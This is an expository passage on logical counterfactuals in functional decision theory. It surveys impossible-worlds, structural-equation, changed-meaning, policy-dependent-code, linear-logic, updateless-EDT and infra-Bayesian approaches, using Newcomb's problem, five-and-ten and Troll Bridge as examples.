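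A defender of FDT could add a rule that a function returning different outputs on different runs counts as a large violation. The closest world would then be one where the output changes on every run. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle how far a world with one false sum is from a world with two. Critics could also object, as they do to Lewis's own list, that nobody can justify such priorities without relying on the counterfactuals they are meant to explain.

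Daniel Nolan proposed a more general rule in 1997, the *strangeness of impossibility condition*. It makes every possible world closer than any impossible one. Ordinary counterfactuals then work as before, because we consult impossible worlds only when the antecedent holds in no possible world.

This condition conflicts with one way of stating FDT's supposition. An agent might suppose "my decision function returns 'two boxes'". This is true in some possible worlds, because she could have run a different function. Nolan's condition makes those worlds the closest, so she supposes that she runs a different function. Under FDT, she is meant to stay certain that she runs A(), and Kocurek notes that this certainty violates the condition. She avoids the conflict if she names the function and supposes "A() returns 'two boxes'", because that is true in no possible world. But then the condition doesn't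 help her choose among the impossible worlds.

Suppose FDT returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem and "cooperate" in the twin dilemma. Schwarz asks whether the second output stays fixed when we suppose that the first is different, which the agent also has to decide. If it doesn't, she might take one box because of what she would lose against her twin in an unrelated problem. An ordering that keeps the second output fixed would avoid this, but someone has to build that feature into the ordering too.

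An agent who relied on logic alone could work out few of the consequences of a supposition. If any set of sentences can count as a world, nearly every general principle about counterfactuals fails under some supposition. For example, if she supposes that a conjunction can be true when its parts are false, she can't even infer "B would be true" from "B and C would be true".

### Structural equations for mathematical facts

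Another family of accounts uses equations instead of closeness. A *structural equation model* has variables, equations stating how some variables depend on others, and an assignment of values that satisfies the equations. To evaluate a conditional, we delete the equation that determines the variable in its antecedent and set that variable to the value the antecedent gives it, as Pearl's do-operator does. We then recalculate whatever depends on that variable. The conditional is true if its consequent holds in the result.

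Philosophers have extended such models to facts that could not have been otherwise. Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley use counterfactuals to analyse explanation in mathematics, and Kocurek groups their 2020 paper with accounts that treat these facts as variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such analyses as enlightening but controversial.

We can apply the method to the agent whose whole program is "return 2 + 3". She wanted to suppose that it returns 10 without changing every other sum of 2 and 3. Let S be the value of 2 + 3, and let F be the program's output. A box also holds two bundles of money plus three more:

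```
S          := 5
F          := S
Act        := F
Prediction := F
Bundles    := S
```

If she sets F to 10, we delete the second equation. Her act and the prediction both become 10, but the box still holds five bundles. No contradiction follows, because we removed the equation that conflicted with her supposition. Setting S to 10 instead would put ten bundles in the box. Setting only Act to 10 would leave the prediction at 5.

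FDT's defenders want this result, but it depends on the fourth equation. The predictor in this example read the program and did the sum himself, so we could equally have written "Prediction := S". The prediction would then stay at 5 when she sets F to 10. Both models give every variable its actual value, so we can't choose between them by checking the arithmetic.

The same choice arises for "if A() had returned 'two boxes'". Someone must supply a variable for the output of A() and an equation that makes the prediction depend on it. To calculate an expected payoff, the agent also needs the payoffs and a probability that the predictor is wrong.

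Philosophers disagree about whether we can understand these equations without counterfactuals. "Prediction := F" seems to mean that the prediction would be different if F were. If so, the method lets us work out complicated counterfactuals from simpler ones, but we must already know the simpler ones, and in mathematics we can't learn them by experiment. Most versions also accept only simple antecedents, such as that one variable has a certain value. With those versions, an agent can suppose that it gives a particular output, but not that some theorem is false without specifying how.

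### Treating the supposition as a change of meaning

Someone who says "If Pluto were still a planet, there would be nine planets" is usually using "planet" as people used it before astronomers changed the definition, not imagining a different Pluto. Kocurek, Jerzak and Rudolph (2020) argue in *Against Conventional Wisdom* that sentences can work this way. They reject the common assumption that we always assess a sentence by our actual linguistic conventions, even when we discuss situations where people use different ones.

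Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, extend this idea to suppositions that contradict logic. In their account, a counterfactual can change the interpretation of logical words such as "not" and "or". A sentence that expresses something impossible in our language may express something possible under another interpretation. To evaluate the conditional, we look for pairs of an interpretation and a possible world that make the antecedent true, and check whether the consequent is also true at those pairs.

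The changed-meaning account produces the same logic as impossible worlds for ordinary combinations of "and", "or", "not" and "if", so the two accounts agree about which of these inferences are valid. They differ in richer languages, and they disagree about what makes a conditional true. The changed-meaning account also preserves general principles that fail when we admit every impossible world. For example, if we suppose that a conjunction can be true when its parts are false, we are using "and" for something other than conjunction, so the supposition is not an exception to the principle about conjunction.

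To apply the account to A(), we reinterpret "A()" as the name of another function, G, which returns "two boxes". This makes the antecedent true, but we still have to choose a world. In one world, the agent runs G and the predictor has foreseen what G returns, so box B is empty and she gets $1,000. In another, she runs G but the predictor has studied her old function, so box B is full and she gets $1,001,000. A third is the actual world, where she still runs her old function, takes one box and gets $1,000,000, since renaming a function doesn't change what anyone does. Her payoff from "two boxes" therefore depends on which world she pairs with the new meaning.

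Kocurek thinks this approach helps explain how we could come to know such conditionals. People can reason about alternative interpretations, so they can explore these pairs without any special insight into impossible worlds. He concedes that the problem in a sense remains, because there is a vast range of interpretations, people consider only a few reasonable ones, and context must determine which. For Newcomb's problem, a theory would have to rule out the second and third pairs and assign probabilities to the rest.

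### Whether the probabilities still make sense

Choosing the right worlds would not be enough if the agent could not assign coherent probabilities to them. Schwarz doubts that she can. Under the supposition that A() returns "two boxes", he argues, she should still be certain of elementary arithmetic, since it is hard to see how she could reason at all if she were unsure whether 0 = 1. This leads to a contradiction:

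1. The agent supposes that A() returns "two boxes", so this has probability 1.
2. The axioms of arithmetic also have probability 1.
3. Those axioms, with the definition of A(), entail that A() does not return "two boxes".
4. In a probability function, anything that certain claims entail is also certain, so "A() does not return 'two boxes'" has probability 1.
5. But a statement and its negation must have probabilities that add up to 1, so by the first step it has probability 0.

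Kocurek states the problem more generally. If the agent supposes a plain contradiction, "A and not A", and gives it probability 1, then A and "not A" must each have probability 1, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. But the axioms again require these two probabilities to add up to 1.

Kocurek replies that the argument confuses the agent's use of "not" with that of the theorist who describes her. The agent may reason in an unusual way under her supposition, but the theorist's "not" always has its classical meaning. For example, an intuitionist logician doesn't accept that every statement is either true or false, so she may not be certain of "A or not A" in her own sense of "not". The theorist can still truly say that, in any given situation, either A holds or it is not the case that A holds.

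Kocurek therefore writes ¬ and ∧ for the agent's "not" and "and", and − and ∩ for the theorist's. If P* is the agent's probability function under the supposition A ∧ ¬A, then:

P*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1

P*(A ∩ −A) = 0

Both can be true, because the agent's ¬A need not mean the same as the theorist's −A. The axioms of probability apply to the theorist's connectives, so P* can obey them. This also answers Schwarz's version. The agent can be certain of both the axioms of arithmetic and "A() returns 'two boxes'", because in the situations she is considering, the axioms do not rule out that output in the theorist's sense.

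The reply shows that a coherent function can exist, but an agent also needs a payoff for each outcome. Suppose the agent considers two equally likely situations. "Box B is empty" is true in both, and "box B is full" is also true in one. These sentences have probabilities of 1 and 0.5, which add up to more than 1, so they can't be the probabilities of two rival outcomes. The theorist can divide the situations into "empty only" and "both empty and full", with a probability of 0.5 each, but must then decide how much money the agent receives from a box that is both. A theory could avoid this by excluding such situations, but it would have to explain why ordinary physical facts must stay consistent when mathematics does not.

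Schwarz also raised the problem because Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt a theorem from Joyce's 1999 book. The theorem derives the rule of maximising expected utility from conditions on rational preference, and it assumes that supposing something leaves the agent's probabilities coherent. Kocurek's reply may show how to meet that assumption, but it doesn't show that the theorem applies to FDT. Schwarz points out that the theorem also requires an act to be certain on the supposition used to evaluate it. If FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmailers, an FDT agent will probably never receive a threat, so it isn't certain that she will refuse one.

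### A logic with two kinds of impossibility

Huang and Wen (2026) try to keep more of our usual reasoning intact under impossible suppositions. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* distinguishes claims that contradict logic from claims that are impossible for other reasons, such as "gold has atomic number 50". Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but someone who supposes otherwise can still reason classically about whether it would be a metal. She couldn't do this if every impossible supposition led to worlds without logic.

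Their system, SCP, therefore has *normal* worlds, which obey classical logic, and *anti-logical* worlds, which need not. Some normal worlds are metaphysically impossible, such as one where gold has atomic number 50. For each supposition, a *selection function* picks the worlds to consult, and a conditional is true if its consequent holds in all of them. The function must obey these rules:

- The supposition holds in every selected world.
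- If the supposition is metaphysically possible, every selected world is metaphysically possible.
- If the supposition is logically possible, every selected world is normal.

The last rule applies Nolan's condition to the boundary between normal and anti-logical worlds. Under these rules, "If I had missed the bus, water would still be H₂O" is true. If we suppose that water is some other substance, classical logic still holds, though the metaphysical fact that water is H₂O need not.

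Huang and Wen give axioms for SCP and prove that they yield exactly the valid inferences. They also prove that the system is decidable, so a program could determine whether any formula is valid. SCP lets the selection function pick no worlds, which would make a conditional vacuously true. They therefore define a stronger system, SCP1, in which the function must pick at least one world, and prove the same results for it.

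How useful this is to an FDT agent depends on how we classify "A() returns 'two boxes'". Huang and Wen treat "Hobbes squared the circle" as logically impossible, so a false claim about a program's output presumably is too. If so, the agent has to consider anti-logical worlds, where she can't even infer that box B would be empty from the claim that box B would be empty and she would take both boxes.

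We could instead treat arithmetic as metaphysically but not logically necessary. The selected worlds would then be normal, and she could reason classically within her supposition. If she knew that, under her supposition, she would take both boxes, box B would be empty, and anyone who takes both when B is empty would get $1,000, she could infer that she would get $1,000. This helps, but she must already know those three conditionals. The definition of A(), all of the relevant arithmetic and the supposed output cannot all hold in a normal world, and SCP does not determine which of them to give up.

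The proof of decidability does not fill this gap. The program would report that the formula "If A() returned 'two boxes', box B would be empty" is not valid, because it is false in some models. It would give the same result for the rival claim that box B would be full. Both results are correct, but the agent wants to know which claim is true in her own situation.

In anti-logical worlds, the modeller stipulates which sentences are true. Huang and Wen discuss the claim that if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. They say SCP1 can make this false unless the model contains a substantive connection between the two events. A model of Newcomb's problem would likewise have to connect the output of A() to the prediction from the start.

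## Avoiding the impossible supposition

Several writers deny that an agent needs to suppose something impossible about A(). Most of them have the agent suppose something that could have been true instead, such as that it runs a different program. This removes the contradiction, but the agent must still work out what else would be different.

### Swapping in a different decision function

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant of this kind, which they call FDT′, and rejected it. An FDT′ agent has a list of decision functions. For each one, she works out how much utility she would get if she used it instead of her own function, d. She then takes the action that the best one outputs. Her own function is the procedure of searching the list, so it is not on the list.

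Suppose the list for Newcomb's problem contains f₁, which takes one box, and f₂, which takes both. The predictor has studied d, so if the agent imagines replacing only her own function, the prediction stays the same. f₂ then earns $1,000 more than f₁, and she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. As with the agent who dropped the belief about her code, the prediction varies with her choice only if she imagines that d itself behaves like f₁ or f₂, which is the impossible supposition again.

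This argument seems to fail when the predictor examines the agent herself. If she had used f₁ all along, the predictor would have studied f₁ and would not have had to misread d. But the argument holds for the twin, who runs d in another room. Giving the agent a new function doesn't change the twin's function unless we also suppose that the twin received the same one. The variant therefore needs a rule for who else gets the replacement.

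### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses *a* in this problem". The possible agents who choose *a* may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter.

His own example shows how far this departs from FDT. A woman knows having a child would make her miserable. She believes her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output had been "no child", she would probably not exist, and she values existing even in misery. Under FDT, she should therefore have the child. If she instead supposes only that she is the kind of agent who has no children, her father's choice stays the same, and she can avoid the misery.

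Schwarz counts FDT's advice here against the theory, and many people would agree. But if an agent holds her father's choice fixed when she supposes that she chooses differently, she needs a reason not to hold her twin's choice fixed too. She could assume that she and her twin would still be the same kind of agent, but she could equally assume this about herself and her father. The supposition is now possible, but someone must still decide which other agents' choices change with hers.

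Schwarz rejects FDT's verdicts, so he does not need this repair. He would rather change what an agent cares about. In his version of the twin dilemma, two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose one prisoner cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own. If her twin stays silent, their combined sentence is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, it is ten years either way. A CDT agent with these preferences therefore has no reason to confess, and she can work this out without logical counterfactuals. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz accepts this because such situations practically never arise.

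### Two readings of "my decision algorithm"

Kocurek makes the "kind of agent" idea more precise. A phrase such as "my password" can mean a particular string of letters or whatever string I use. If my password has eight letters, it could have had ten only in the second sense, because I could have chosen a different string.

"My decision algorithm" has the same two readings: it can refer to δ, the particular function the agent actually uses, or to δ̂, whichever function she uses in the world we are considering. If δ picks one box, "δ picks two boxes" is impossible, but "δ̂ picks two boxes" is true in every world where she uses a function that picks both. Kocurek argues that the second reading probably gives the verdicts FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking problem and Death in Damascus. It also suits people better, since few of us know which function describes our decisions.

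The two readings give the same results if the agent meets a condition that Kocurek calls *Counterfactual Robustness*:

P(δ̂ = δ || δ̂ picks a) = P(δ̂ = δ || δ picks a) = 1

In words, she stays certain that δ is the function she uses, whether she supposes that her function picks a or that δ does. (Kocurek's δ gives each option x in a decision problem Δ a value, so he writes "δ picks a" as argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a.)

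We can see why the readings then agree by going through Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent meets the condition.

1. She supposes that δ̂ picks two boxes.
2. She is still certain that δ̂ is δ, so she is also certain that δ picks two boxes.
3. If she starts by supposing that δ picks two boxes, the same reasoning makes her certain that δ̂ does.
4. Each supposition makes the other certain, so by the rule for equivalent suppositions they have the same results.

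Both readings then value two-boxing at $11,000, but both also require her to accept an impossibility.

Now suppose she is only 60% confident that she uses δ. Otherwise she uses some other function, which takes one box, and supposing something about δ does not change these odds. If she supposes that δ̂ picks two boxes, the predictor has studied a two-boxer, and two-boxing is still worth $11,000. If she supposes that δ picks two boxes, there is a 40% chance that the predictor studied a different function:

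Probability that box B is full = 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.402

Value of two boxes = 0.402 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $403,000

One-boxing is worth $990,000 on both readings, so she takes one box. The readings would lead to different choices only if she were less than about 0.1% confident that she uses δ.

An agent who doesn't know her own function can suppose that she uses a two-boxing function without supposing anything impossible. The difficulty now concerns which agents she might have been. Something must explain why she uses that function, such as a different upbringing, and that explanation might change other things that affect her payoff.

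### An agent that has read its own code

Kocurek concedes that some agents may meet his condition. A person might learn her own algorithm through years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and a decision theorist might be so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. The condition is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and FDT was developed with such agents in mind.

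*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a speculative essay, proposes that an FDT agent make the impossible supposition and then discard it. If FDT recommends taking one box, supposing that it recommends taking two lets us prove anything, including 0 = 1. The agent could discard every supposition that has this effect and take the action that remains. But this works only if FDT already has a recommendation. The agent was supposed to reach that recommendation by comparing its options, which it can't do if the method discards all but one.

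Jessica Taylor, who has written several essays on the problem, describes it from the agent's point of view. A robot reads that its source code is A, feels free to do X or Y, and does X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. Taylor offers two ways to make sense of the robot's earlier feeling of freedom without supposing that A returned Y.

### No fact about the action not taken

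According to Taylor's *counterfactual non-realism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y, only the actions it takes and the observations it makes. While deciding, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider several possibilities and compare them using material conditionals.

In the five-or-ten choice, the robot works out "if I take the $5, I get $5" and "if I take the $10, I get $10", and takes the $10. Afterwards it can run its code and learn that it was always going to take the $10. "If I took the $5, I got $1,000,000" is then also true, because its "if" clause is false. On this view, the question of what would really have happened if the robot had taken the $5 has no answer, so the robot doesn't have to give one.

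One drawback is that an observer with enough computing power to know what the robot will do can't use the same conditionals to judge the choice. The robot may also become certain of its action too early, which leads to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Taylor thinks a non-realist probably needs the chicken rule to prevent this, and she accepts that Troll Bridge is then a problem.

Non-realism therefore removes the impossible world, but it depends on the robot knowing enough to prove what each bill is worth and not enough to prove which one it takes. Someone has to write this condition into the description of what the robot knows when it decides.

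### A different choice means different code

Taylor's other proposal is *policy-dependent source code*. The robot's policy specifies what it does after every possible observation, including reading its own code. The same program can't produce two policies, so if the robot had a different policy, it would have different code.

Suppose program A takes the $10. The robot reads A and considers what would have happened if it had taken the $5. A program that takes the $5 at this point can't be A, so the robot would have read a different program, B. It compares a world where its programmers wrote A and it gets $10 with a world where they wrote B and it gets $5. Neither world contains a contradiction. Taylor argues that this also blocks the spurious proof. The proof shows that A takes the $5, but when the robot considers taking the $10, it supposes that its program is not A. She concludes that the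 robot doesn't need the chicken rule.

If the programmers wrote B, the past must have differed too, since something led them to write it. Taylor expects this to trace back to different random events, initial conditions or even laws of physics.

Demski thinks this could lead to bad decisions. He imagines an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left for $10 and going right for $5. After many rounds, only an odd program would go right. The most likely worlds with such a program may be ones where the game is so rare that nobody prepared the program for it, and in those worlds going right might well pay $100. The agent would then go right for a reward that its own world doesn't offer.

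Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals have the stranger consequence that the agent must suppose a calculation of the best action returns "right". She finds it much easier to suppose that an agent that goes right is not maximising, or is maximising something else. That is easier to imagine, but it doesn't answer Demski's worry that the agent will use the wrong payoff. Taylor compared the remaining problem to the one in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and expected her proposal to have a lot in common with EDT. Demski found the proposal more plausible after the exchange but still expected his objection to succeed.

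A reader suggested supposing that the program is A′, which is identical to A except that it returns the other action here. This small change would keep the payoffs close to the real ones. But Taylor had already warned that the troll at the bridge might punish special cases added to the code as a dumb reason for crossing. We would also need to know whether the programmers gave A′ to the agent's twin. Supposing A′ avoids the contradiction, but the difficulty is now in choosing a prior over programs and the ways people come to write them.

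### Choices that use up a resource

Taylor later modelled the five-or-ten choice in *linear logic*, where using a premise consumes it. For example, if a vending machine sells candy bars and gumballs for $1 each, someone with $1 can buy either one but not both.

Let M be the agent's program, and let Ret(M, x) mean that M returns x. The sign ⊗ means "and". The agent has four rules:

```
TakeFive:     Start    → End ⊗ $5  ⊗ ITookFive
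TakeTen:      Start    → End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen
MachineFive:  ITookFive → Ret(M, "Five")
MachineTen:   ITookTen  → Ret(M, "Ten")
```

The agent looks for a proof that leads from Start to as much money as possible and carries out the proof it finds. It can build a proof with TakeFive or one with TakeTen. Each consumes Start, so the agent can't use both, and the logic never contains a fact about what happens under each option. The agent holds the token that lets it infer what M returns only after it acts.

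Suppose the agent is assured beforehand that M returns "Five". The agent could take the $10, infer that M returns "Ten", and reach a contradiction, from which it could prove that it gets $1,000,000. An agent that wants the largest guaranteed amount would therefore take the $10, so the assurance can't have been correct. Taylor acknowledges that proof-searching agents already use essentially this solution.

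One reader asked what linear logic adds and pointed out that it could make matters worse. If an agent could use "my program returns 'one box'" only once, it could not apply it to both the predictor's reasoning and its own act. Taylor avoids this by treating statements about M as ordinary, reusable ones. She thinks linear logic's advantages are that it avoids an infinite search for proofs and handles choices with several steps more neatly. The work moved her back towards non-realism, though not confidently. She had become more worried that policy-dependent source code needs a collection of deterministic universes rather than one.

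This model moves the difficulty into the description of the problem. The modeller specifies what each bill pays and forbids the agent to infer M's output before it acts. Taylor notes that the construction would fail if M had to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could then run M first. In Newcomb's problem, the modeller could add a rule that fills box B if M returns "one box". Such a rule is easy to write if the predictor runs M, but it doesn't help if the predictor only roughly resembles M.

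### Whether any account can do without counterfactuals

Leong, who proposed erasing the agent's knowledge of its own choice, claims that counterfactuals make sense only in terms of other counterfactuals. Leong offered a prize for work on this claim.

Part of the argument is that defending a way of reasoning because it works well already relies on a counterfactual, namely that agents who reasoned another way would have done worse. Similarly, Leong argues that to say an experiment could refute a theory, we need claims such as "if we ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false". Leong sees counterfactual reasoning as an evolved heuristic that we can't avoid using.

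A participant in the discussion agreed that there may be no deeper notion behind people's use of counterfactuals. In his view, a brain builds a model of the world, and "counterfactual reasoning" refers to many different operations on that model. Explaining a poor choice in Newcomb's problem would then require looking at the person's life history rather than finding a better theory of counterfactuals.

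The claim applies to Taylor's proposals too. Leong liked policy-dependent source code but thought that justifying it would lead back to the question of what counterfactuals are for. Leong was less impressed that linear logic avoids spurious proofs. Only systems that use a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one have that problem, so avoiding it is weak evidence that a system is right.

If Leong is correct, nobody will derive counterfactuals from facts that contain none. We could still test one counterfactual against others, much as we test a dictionary definition against other words. But an agent's designer would have to choose which counterfactuals to start from, so the circularity explains why the difficulty keeps reappearing in new places but doesn't resolve it.

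### Updateless EDT

EDT needs no impossible supposition, because it treats an act as evidence. Its trouble was that it let too many correlations count. An updateless EDT agent tries to avoid this by choosing a whole policy with the beliefs she had before observing anything:

Choose the policy π with the highest E[U | I follow π]

In Newcomb's problem, following a one-boxing policy is evidence that the box is full, so the one-boxing policy is worth $990,000 and the two-boxing policy $11,000, the same values as under FDT.

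She also refuses to pay in response to the letter about termites. Suppose 1% of houses have termites, and her policy is no evidence about whether hers is one of them. If she would pay, she receives the letter whenever the house is clean:

Expected loss from paying = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Expected loss from refusing = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

A problem of Kosoy's shows why the agent needs to choose her whole policy at once. A predictor flips a coin and shows the agent the result, and she presses button A, B or C. C always pays $3. A and B pay $4 if the predictor expects her to press the same button after the other result, and nothing otherwise. If she sees heads and thinks she is equally likely to press each button after tails, A and B are each worth only 1/3 × $4 = $1.33, so she presses C. If she instead conditions on the policy "press A either way", she expects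 $4.

An agent's decision can depend on what she conditions on. Suppose she has an even chance of receiving some money and thinks there is only a 10% chance that she would dance on receiving it. She treats the policy "if I receive money, I dance" as a material conditional, which is true if she gets no money (probability 0.5) or gets money and dances (probability 0.05). Conditioning on this policy lowers her chance of receiving money to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. Conditioning on the opposite policy, "if I receive money, I do not dance", lowers it only to 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%. She would therefore decide not to dance to keep the money likely, although dancing has no effect on whether she gets it.

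Demski calls this the happy dance problem. The agent can avoid it by conditioning on a statement about a function, such as "A(money) = dance". But Demski points out that a function specifies what the agent would do given observations it never makes, so using one means accepting some counterfactuals.

Updateless EDT avoids the impossible supposition, but it also assumes a suitable prior. The prior must give each policy some chance. Yudkowsky and Soares note a similar condition for standard EDT, which takes one box unless the agent is already certain she will take both. The prior must also omit the wrong links, because an agent whose prior links smoking policies to the lesion still refrains from smoking. And it must contain the right links, such as those between source code and behaviour. Finding these takes reasoning, so Demski sees no reason to trust the agent's beliefs about them if she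 ignores what she has learned about logic as well as what she has observed.

### Infra-Bayesian decision theory

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced it as a change to Bayesian decision theory for situations where the true environment lies outside every hypothesis the agent can consider, or where the environment simulates what the agent will do. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and chooses the policy whose worst case is best.

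*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies this to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The state of the world includes the policy that the predictor expects. If the agent does anything else, the model reaches a "logical contradiction" and stops. A contradiction adds nothing to the expected loss, so it can never be the worst case. With a loss of 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000, the agent's options are:

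| Agent's policy | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000, loss 0 | Contradiction, loss 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes | Contradiction, loss 0 | $1,000, loss 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box. It has no belief about which policy the predictor expects, and it never supposes that its own program returns something else. If an agent that plays repeatedly has this model among its hypotheses, it must settle on one-boxing to keep its long-run regret low.

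The model also handles probabilities, because a contradiction can remove part of the total probability. If 1% of houses have termites, the updateless EDT agent's worst-case loss is $10,990 if it pays the blackmailer and $10,000 if it refuses, so it refuses.

In *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, a reader objected that in Newcomb's problem this is just EDT with zero credence in wrong predictions. The respondent agreed but said that the theories differ on other problems. Another critic complained that the device's output just reflects the modeller's assumptions. This is largely true of the table above, since the modeller has declared a mismatch between act and prediction contradictory, and the agent does not discover that link by examining the predictor.

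The method can also fail when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to take one box on seeing it full. Suppose the agent would take one box in that case, but the model's predictor expects it to take both. Box B is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and its action never contradicts the prediction. The worst case is therefore as bad as it would be for a two-boxer.

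Kosoy calls a problem *pseudocausal* if its outcome does not depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero. The transparent problem becomes pseudocausal if the predictor sometimes fills the box even when she expects two-boxing, say 10% of the time. Each time she wrongly expects two-boxing, there is then a 10% chance that the agent finds the box full and contradicts her by one-boxing. After 50 such rounds, the hypothesis that she expects two-boxing keeps only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its weight. One-boxing is therefore the better policy when the problem is repeated.

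Kosoy presented a more general version, now called *disambiguative decision theory*, at a 2025 conference on agent foundations. She proves that it agrees with FDT once a problem has repeated enough times, provided the problem meets a stability condition somewhat weaker than pseudocausality. Because she considers FDT's counterfactuals ill-defined, she prefers to state the result in terms of whether an agent would gain by binding itself in advance. Oddly, adding the same constant to every loss can change the agent's choice under her theory. A version without this feature exists, but Kosoy thinks it is incompatible with learning.

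Researchers have begun to implement these ideas. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a program for simple repeated choices and Newcomb-like problems. It cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues for problems where rewards depend on the agent's policy. In these problems, agents that learn a value for each action can't settle on a policy that stops looking best once they follow it, even if it earns the most. One-boxing can be such a policy, so the program evaluates whole policies rather than individual actions.

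An infra-Bayesian agent replaces the impossible supposition with a rule about which combinations of policy and prediction can occur. The difficulty then lies in describing the problem, or in specifying the set of hypotheses if the agent has to learn that description. Demski finds it plausible that such an agent would learn to cross the troll's bridge by rejecting any hypothesis that does badly there. He adds that this could solve the problem without showing what the correct reasoning is.
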